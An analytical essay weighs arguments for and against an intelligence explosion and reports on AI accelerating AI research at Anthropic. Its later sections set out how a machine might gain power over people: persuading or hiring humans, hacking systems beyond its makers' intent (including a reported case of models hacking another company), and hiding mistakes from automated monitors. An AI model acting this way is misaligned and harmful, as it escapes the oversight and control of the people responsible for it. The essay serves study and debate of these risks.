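Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Scientific American quotes him as saying that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Yet Good opened his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building one early. According to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he also thought one would probably appear in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

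Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 20% better than itself. After 38 generations, the latest machine will be about 1,000 times as good as the first. But if the improvements halve each time, to 10%, 5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than 46% better than the first, although every generation is better than the last.

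Bostrom expresses the same point as a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve further. Suppose the machine does all the work itself, so the effort doubles when its intelligence doubles, and the first doubling takes a year.

| When intelligence doubles, further improvement becomes | Time taken by the first four doublings |
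|---|---|
| Half as hard | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months |
| Neither easier nor harder | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| Twice as hard | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

In the top row, the formula gives infinite intelligence within two years, which can't literally happen. In the bottom row, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that improvement will probably get harder. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs exceptionally strong evidence.

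One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Using AI systems as researchers would not remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would still run out.

Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. Chips are running into physical limits too, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

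Finally, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks.

Bostrom's case for the top row of the table relied on the history of computing. He supposed the capacity of AI systems might double every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in hardware and software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. By 2014, improving chips at the same pace took 18 times as much research as in 1971. The best chips also had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

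Thorstad also warns against extending a rising curve. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that implied the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations forecast in 2019 that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

These objections are strong against an explosion that continues indefinitely, but weaker against the claim that machines will overtake us. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Growth that later slows could still meet this definition. Chess programs' ratings rose only steadily as computing power multiplied, but that was enough to take them from beginner level to far beyond Kasparov. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little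 beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore matter less if machines need only a modest lead over the best human research teams to change who is in charge.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up the company's work.

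In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

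Anthropic based these figures on its internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work carries a risk.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the research. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

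But research can speed up a great deal before machines do all of it. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in a report on the risks of its models.

METR then studied Anthropic's pace with access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion, published in November, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. When METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it got 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In September Anthropic had found no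 sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR's range includes values well below 2.

METR's estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the result. The estimate is still more informative than the informal polls in which some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

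Machines are therefore probably helping people build better machines faster, which is part of what Good expected. But an explosion would require the pace to keep rising as the models improve, rather than double only once, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

People also still do an important part of the work. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes the main remaining gap as "research taste", the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This fits the experiment in which AI agents did all the engineering for two research papers but pursued their ideas badly.

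According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three possible futures in which progress might stall, continue with people in charge, or lead to machines taking over the development of their successors. In the second, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the curves of progress show no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since world population growth also showed no sign of slowing in 1960 but later slowed.

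### Kelly on thinking and experiments

Even a machine that thought much better than people might not be able to do much more than they can. In his essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly criticises "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. That also takes experiments, and cells take time to grow. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

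One could reply that a machine would run its experiments in simulation. Kelly answers that a simulation can be faster than reality only if it leaves something out, and that we have to test it against reality to know whether the missing part matters. He is right on both points, but the missing part often hardly matters. Astronomers can calculate a century of eclipses in moments while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its motion. A cell is much harder to simplify, so Kelly's argument is stronger for medicine than for astronomy.

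Kelly applies the same argument to Good's intelligence explosion. He says we have no evidence that thinking about intelligence is enough to create more of it, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes trial and error as well as data. AI researchers do need experiments, but they run them on computers, so more computers and better programs can speed up the work in a way that isn't possible with a growing cell. But training a large model still takes a long time, and the supply of chips is limited.

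Kelly accepts that AI could make discovery significantly faster, so his argument is mainly against instant progress. It is also less relevant to kinds of power that don't require new science. Someone who wants to break into a computer or win an election can mostly use known methods.

### Henrich on culture

*Limits to Learning*, a blog post that applies the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* to AI, argues that people came to dominate other animals through accumulated culture rather than individual brilliance. Each generation copies what earlier ones discovered and occasionally adds something.

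The post gives the example of European explorers who starved in the Arctic. They were as intelligent as the Inuit who lived there but didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. Similarly, Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although a ten-year-old can now learn a much better system. Culture made our bodies weaker, because people with tools and cooked food had less need for strong muscles and jaws.

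If this is right, a single brilliant machine might be more like a lost explorer than a conqueror. *Limits to Learning* argues that a machine could not take over the world at the first attempt, because it would have to learn how by trying and visibly failing. The paper also presents a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having all the research papers of the next fifty years, and a scientist would be sensible to choose the papers.

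The post goes too far when it claims that individual chimpanzees are about as intelligent as individual people. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Washoe among people and taught her sign language. She learned roughly 130 signs but never held the kind of conversation a four-year-old can. Being able to absorb a culture is itself a mental ability, which the post partly accepts when it says that evolution prepared human brains to imitate.

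Machines also absorb culture well, because language models learn from human writing and every copy keeps what the original learned. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026. If each one recorded the result of a different experiment, every agent could use all 30,000 results, whereas a human researcher could not read that many papers in a year.

Sharing ideas has limits because most new ideas are bad. A culture also needs a way to select the good ones, and identical copies may all approve the same mistake. *Limits to Learning* adds that AlphaGo Zero learned so quickly because it could generate as many practice games as it needed, and that real-world data is harder to get.

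If human power comes from shared culture, as Henrich argues, a sudden takeover by one isolated machine is less plausible. But a system that can copy and share what it knows is then a more serious competitor than a solitary genius, so his account does not make people's lead over many cooperating machines any safer.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be better at everything?

People control the forests where squirrels live without having a better memory for acorns, which suggests that gaining power over others doesn't require being better at everything. A machine could likewise gain power over people if it were far enough ahead in the abilities that matter most and had at least some ability in the others it needed.

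*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with imaginary scores out of 100 for three kinds of intelligence. It measures a machine's power by multiplying the scores, so a weakness in one area reduces the value of strengths in the others.

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

If all three machines are equally hard to build, the most powerful is the one that is brilliant with people and poor at everything else. The numbers are invented, so they show only that an uneven machine *could* be the most powerful. By the same formula, a machine that scores zero in any area has no power at all. But a reader points out in a comment on the post that a person working with such a machine can supply what it lacks. For example, a program that can only design viruses is harmless until someone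 uses it.

Christof Koch gives two examples in Scientific American of narrow systems that could be disastrous. A program designed to maximise investment returns above all else might start a war after betting on the industries that would profit. A military program connected to nuclear missiles might strike first because it calculated that more of its own country's people would die if it waited. The danger in the missile example comes mostly from people having connected the program to weapons. A much more intelligent program without access to weapons might be safer.

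Skill at technical work could be enough to start Good's process. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) opens with a story in which a team builds an AI that is far behind people in social skills but extraordinary at programming AI systems. The story is fiction, but its reasoning is sound. A machine doesn't need good social skills to design a better machine, and the better machine might also have better social skills.

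Planning and persuasion could make up for gaps in a machine's other abilities. A machine that can't use a screwdriver can pay or persuade someone else to use one, and AI has already out-argued champion debaters in writing. Hacking can also give a machine access to things its makers did not intend it to have. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found in 2026 that its models had hacked another company's systems.

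Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind have not yet shown enough. He discusses Joseph Carlsmith's version, which relies on fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Thorstad replies that these could lead to financial disasters or misfired weapons, but that destroying humanity or permanently ruining its prospects takes much more. He says that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

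He is right that nobody has shown in detail how an uneven machine would do this. But a catastrophe could kill millions of people without ending humanity, and Koch's examples don't require general superiority. Even for more extreme outcomes, the machine would not have to be better than people at everything, though it would probably need a wider range of abilities because people would fight back and it would have to adapt.

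### What would a remaining human lead protect?

A human lead in some ability protects people if a machine needs that ability to do harm and can't get it another way. The trick that beats the Go program KataGo is an example, because the program has to respond to it on the board and can't ask anyone for help. People might defeat a machine with a similar blind spot in planning, but they would have to find the blind spot in time, and nobody noticed KataGo's for years.

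People's lead in dexterity would protect them less. A machine that needed a laboratory technician could hire one, and the technician might not know what the work was for. The lead would still slow the machine down and give people a chance to refuse the work. It would disappear if robots became skilful and numerous enough to do the work themselves.

Our lead in research taste protects us mainly from machines that develop their successors entirely by themselves. It did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured, because people supplied the taste and machines did much of the other work. Competing companies also have a reason to train machines to develop research taste.

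The most valuable advantage people could keep would be the ability to notice when a machine is doing something wrong, and the power to stop it. Anthropic already relies on machines for much of this work. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action of the company's research agents before they carry it out. Another automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. If machines learned to hide their mistakes from these monitors, still being better at tasks like folding shirts would not help people much. But if people and their tools could reliably catch such mistakes, people might stay in charge of machines that beat them at almost everything else.
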